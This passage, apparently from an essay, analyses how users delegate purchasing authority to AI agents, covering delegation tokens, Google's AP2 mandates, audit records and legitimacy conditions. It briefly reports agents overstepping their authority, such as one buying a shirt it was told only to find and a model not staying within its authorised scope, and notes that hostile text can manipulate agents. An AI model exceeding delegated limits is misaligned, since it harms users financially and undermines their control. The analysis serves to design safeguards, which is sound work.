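3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and can state the agent's goal, the limits on what it may do, an expiry time and a way to revoke it.
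4. A booking site verifies the tokens before it gives the agent access.

The limits in step 3 can apply to tasks or to resources, such as files, websites and tools. Resources are easier to control, because software can list the permitted ones and refuse access to the rest. But people prefer to state limits in ordinary words, which South and colleagues consider too ambiguous to enforce directly, so they propose having a language model translate the limits into formal rules. For example, a user might write that an AI agent may use the folders about "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones. The model turns this into rules that name each folder, and the user corrects and approves the rules before ordinary software applies them.

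This approach would protect the traveller's medical appointment well. She could let the AI agent read her calendar but not change it, and give it no access to her email or the clinic's website. The agent would then have no way to cancel the appointment, however badly it misread her instruction. The approach would do little to stop the agent from buying a non-refundable ticket, because the same airline site sells refundable and non-refundable tickets. South and colleagues suggest authorising purchases at specific booking services with a spending limit, but a limit that allows a $760 refundable ticket also allows a $700 non-refundable one.

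South and colleagues acknowledge that a user may miss a subtle error in the translation, especially in a long set of rules, and that hostile text could influence the model that writes the rules. Rules can also become outdated as the task changes.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, while an AI agent can come up with actions that nobody listed. In their design, the system rechecks the conditions of a delegation at each request. For example, an employee's AI agent might be allowed to read her mailbox only inside the company's network. If one AI agent passes work to another, the second must have a narrower scope than the first. These checks let permissions respond to changing circumstances, but somebody still has to write the conditions. An access system can check the time and the network, but it is unlikely to have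 a rule for less predictable circumstances, such as a traveller's mother falling ill.

### Authorisation as a signed purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) treats authorisation as a signed statement about a purchase. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which covers version 0.2, assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hostile text from manipulating a language model, so it treats the AI agent as a possible attacker. The user approves purchases on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model.

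Each purchase involves two mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what the user has authorised. The checkout mandate identifies what she is buying and goes to the seller. The payment mandate gives the amount, the recipient and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both contain the same cryptographic fingerprint of the seller's offer, so a thief cannot use the payment mandate for a different order.

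If the user is present, the AI agent fills a basket and the seller signs an offer for its contents. The trusted surface then shows her the finished purchase. When she approves it, perhaps with her fingerprint, she signs both mandates. This is much like paying on an ordinary website.

If she will be absent, the AI agent first shows her its interpretation of her request. She approves this and signs "open" versions of both mandates, which contain only her limits and a public key that lets other companies recognise the agent's signature. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the final, "closed" mandates itself. The seller and the payment companies check its signature and compare the purchase with her limits. A seller that is unsure whether its product meets her conditions can require her to come back and confirm.

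Version 0.2 has standard limits for sellers, products, payment methods, payment dates, the size of a payment and the total of repeated payments, but none for refunds or travel dates. The product limit lists the identification codes of acceptable items, such as a red shoe and a blue shoe, and the check fails if the basket contains anything extra. That would stop travel insurance sold as a separate item. But to limit flights this way, a traveller would have to find and list the code of every acceptable flight, which means doing most of the shopping herself.

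AP2 also works only where other companies support it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which connects AI agents with shops, activates AP2 mandates only if both the seller and the shopping platform offer them. AP2's original roadmap for version 0.1 focused on purchases made with the user present, so the rules for absent users are newer. Lumar, which assesses websites, reported that Google had given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026. As of July, Lumar had found no verified case of an outside company using AP2 in a working product.

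### What the record proves in a dispute

According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the parties can use verified mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user and each company saw. This could settle many disputes if the user was present. For example, the seller's signed offer can include its refund policy, so a traveller who approved a screen showing "non-refundable" would struggle to deny that the airline had told her.

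If she was absent, she saw only the limits. The record would show that her AI agent accepted a $700 non-refundable fare within the limits she had signed, but not that she had agreed to give up a refund. Neither mandate has a field for her original sentence, and the specification does not define how the AI agent turns it into limits. A mistake in that step would produce a valid mandate for something she did not want.

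A mandate's value as evidence also depends on who signed it. AP2 allows the company that supplies the AI agent to run the trusted surface and sign mandates with its own key after obtaining the user's approval. The record then proves that the company said she approved. An airline might reasonably accept that, but it is weak evidence if her dispute is with the company.

Card networks can check the payment mandate before they release a payment credential for one purchase, much as Mastercard's system tied a customer's approval to a single flight. The protocol's designers aim to supply evidence that networks can use in their own liability rules, but the protocol does not determine who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

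*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Aashis Luitel, Fortune, 2026) describes how a user's instruction to an AI agent can fail to reach a retailer. A user asks the agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. An access token she approved weeks earlier may still allow purchases, so the retailer sees valid authority. Only the agent's provider has her instruction not to buy.

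Luitel wants a record that ties the user's account and the AI agent to a particular task, with limits for that task and a check before each action. Investigators should also be able to link different companies' records and detect later changes to them. The provider would keep the original request alongside the limits derived from it. That would help the traveller a great deal, because an arbitrator could compare the two.

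The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, takes up part of this idea. It would generally require AI agents with authority to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user had delegated authority. But as Fortune points out, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies' systems.

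According to PYMNTS, the American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol records the terms a merchant offered and what the AI agent agreed to, and halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. It could therefore preserve the arbitration clause that the traveller never saw and show that her software accepted it, but this would not prove that she had authorised the software to do so. The protocol might also let a cheap ticket from a familiar airline through without asking for approval, even though the clause could matter more to her than the price.

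### Training the model to interpret instructions

Developers also write down how their models should interpret instructions, and train the models accordingly. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gained a section on the scope of autonomy in 2025. Under that section, the model and the user should share an understanding of which smaller goals the model may pursue in a high-stakes task, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop to ask. The model should also avoid side effects the user would probably not want, and tell her about unexpected ones.

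Anthropic asks its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For instance, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want a different argument.

On this approach, the person authorises what a sensible reader would take her to mean. This is close to the Restatement's rule for human legal agents. It is the only approach here that can protect the medical appointment if nobody has thought to restrict access to it. An agent that read the traveller's request too literally would treat $3,000 as her only condition, and one that read it too liberally would reorganise her whole month. A model that follows either company's guidance should leave the appointment alone or ask about it.

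The airline cannot check how well a model has understood its user, and the user may not find out about a misunderstanding until something goes wrong. Models also fail to follow their developers' rules, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. South and colleagues favour external limits because even a model that someone has tricked cannot use a resource it has no access to. The traveller needs both external limits and the model's judgement, because the limits can stop harms that somebody foresaw and the model has to deal with the rest.

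### The holiday as a digital mandate

Suppose the traveller's software turns "book me a week's holiday for under $3,000" into the following mandate, after asking her a few questions.

| Field | Entry | Standard limit in AP2 version 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $3,000 in total | Yes, as a total for repeated payments |
| Travel dates | Seven nights in May | No, only the dates of payment |
| Merchants | Two named airlines and two named booking sites | Yes |
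| Expiry | 48 hours after she signs | Yes |
| Acts that need confirmation | Buying a ticket or room without a full refund; buying anything except flights and a hotel | No |

The wording of the budget matters because she may buy the flight and the hotel separately. If the mandate only capped each payment at $3,000, the AI agent could spend $2,900 on flights and another $2,900 on a hotel.

Developers can add new kinds of limit, such as one for refunds. If a seller's software does not recognise a limit, it must treat the check as failed, and the seller may then ask the traveller to approve the purchase herself. An unfamiliar limit would still protect her, but she could have to approve every purchase from such a seller.

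If sellers enforced every field, the mandate would have these effects on the five acts:

| Act | Effect of the mandate |
|---|---|
| Booking a refundable flight within the budget | Permits it |
| Accepting a non-refundable fare | Blocks it until she confirms |
| Adding travel insurance | Blocks it until she confirms |
| Accepting an arbitration clause and sending passport data to a broker | Does not mention it |
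| Cancelling the medical appointment | Does not mention it |

The mandate permits purchases from a booking site but does not cover the site's terms. The list of merchants does not keep her passport data from the broker, because it controls only who receives her money. The clinic isn't selling anything, so it would never ask to see a mandate.

A detailed mandate to buy flights and a hotel is evidence that the traveller authorised those purchases, and little else. The Kentucky court that interpreted Mrs Duncan's power of attorney reasoned similarly when it used the specific powers to narrow the general words. A company might argue that the traveller chose to leave her clinic out of the field for acts that need confirmation, but a form about buying travel gives nobody a reason to think about her clinic.

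### Narrow limits and wide ones

The traveller could close some of these gaps by adding more limits, but signing the narrowest possible mandate, which would name one flight, one seller and one price, would be the same as approving the purchase. A mandate that required confirmation for a long list of acts would also bring back step-by-step approval, along with the fatigue that made Anthropic's testers approve dangerous commands. A mandate that contained only the $3,000 limit would add nothing to her original sentence except a signature.

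Different limits have different drawbacks. A short list of merchants causes no interruptions, but she may miss a cheaper fare elsewhere, or get no holiday if the listed airlines sell out. If the AI agent must ask her about refunds, it will interrupt her, and a fare may sell out while she is asleep. She can therefore choose to narrow only some of the fields.

South and colleagues describe a rule that would help with acts the user didn't anticipate. Software allows whatever she has explicitly approved, blocks whatever she has forbidden and prompts her about anything else. The AI agent would have to ask before it used the clinic's website. But the result depends on what the rules classify. If they classify websites, the software won't prompt her about an arbitration clause on an approved site.

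Dividing actions by their consequences might work better. The AI agent could make any booking that the traveller can cancel for free, but would have to ask before giving up a refund, accepting unusual terms or changing anything outside the trip. This resembles the express-grant rules for powers of attorney and, like them, depends on a well-chosen list, which the provider is better placed than the traveller to write.

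### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

A mandate records what someone authorised at one moment. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a workshop paper from September 2026, considers the whole relationship between a user and an AI agent. It proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation:

1. **Authorisation.** Users can decide which activities they delegate, and can change or withdraw that decision. Default settings and broad acceptance of a platform's conditions are not enough.
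2. **Bounded scope.** The AI agent has clear limits, such as a spending cap or kinds of decision that need renewed permission.
3. **Intelligible oversight.** Users can work out what the AI agent did, under what authority and for what reason, without understanding its technical design.
4. **Contestability.** Users can interrupt, revise or refuse what the AI agent does, even if it followed its instructions consistently.
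5. **Preservation of practical capacities.** Repeated delegation does not wear away users' ability to supervise and judge.

The holiday mandate meets the first two conditions fairly well, at least for purchases. It helps with the third by recording what the AI agent bought, but it doesn't record why the agent chose that flight. The fourth is harder to meet, since withdrawing her authorisation after the agent buys a ticket will not recover her $700.

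None of the protocols addresses the fifth condition, which is also the most debatable. A person who has always used a travel agency has no fare-comparison skills to lose, and someone else may be happy to lose theirs. Mateescu accepts that delegation is often necessary, and is more concerned about people becoming unable to supervise it. A traveller who no longer knows what a week in Lisbon usually costs cannot tell that a $2,990 package is a bad deal. But this harm builds up over years, so it could be a good reason to redesign the product without showing that she did not consent to a particular booking.

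Mateescu drew the conditions from earlier writing on delegation, automation and oversight, and did not test them on users. They are more useful for assessing a product than for deciding who owes what for a ticket.

### Signing and understanding

Even a complete record might not show that the traveller understood what she had signed. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorisation, but not whether anyone had validly granted it authority. They are promoting their own system, in which people would register AI agents and attach machine-readable legal documents to them, but their criticism does not depend on whether that system works. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for obtaining informed consent, but the protocol's checks cover signatures and limits. They cannot detect that a traveller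 thought "flexible fare" meant a full refund when it meant a free change of date.

A defender of digital mandates could reply that signatures on paper have the same weakness. People sign contracts without reading them, and courts generally hold them to those contracts anyway. If a traveller could escape any mandate by saying she had not understood it, sellers would have little reason to accept one. This is a good argument for protecting the airline, as it is when a traveller clicks "allow" out of habit.

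The reply is much weaker for the company that supplied the AI agent. Its software drafted the limits and may have controlled the screen on which she approved them. If its logs show that she approved twelve limits in two seconds, the logs support her case more than the company's.

Before she signs, the company could also show her two sample trips that the mandate would allow, one of them with a fare she would lose if she fell ill, and ask whether she would be happy with each. Her answers would be better evidence of what she meant than a signature under a list of limits, although they would cover only the kinds of trip the company thought to show her.
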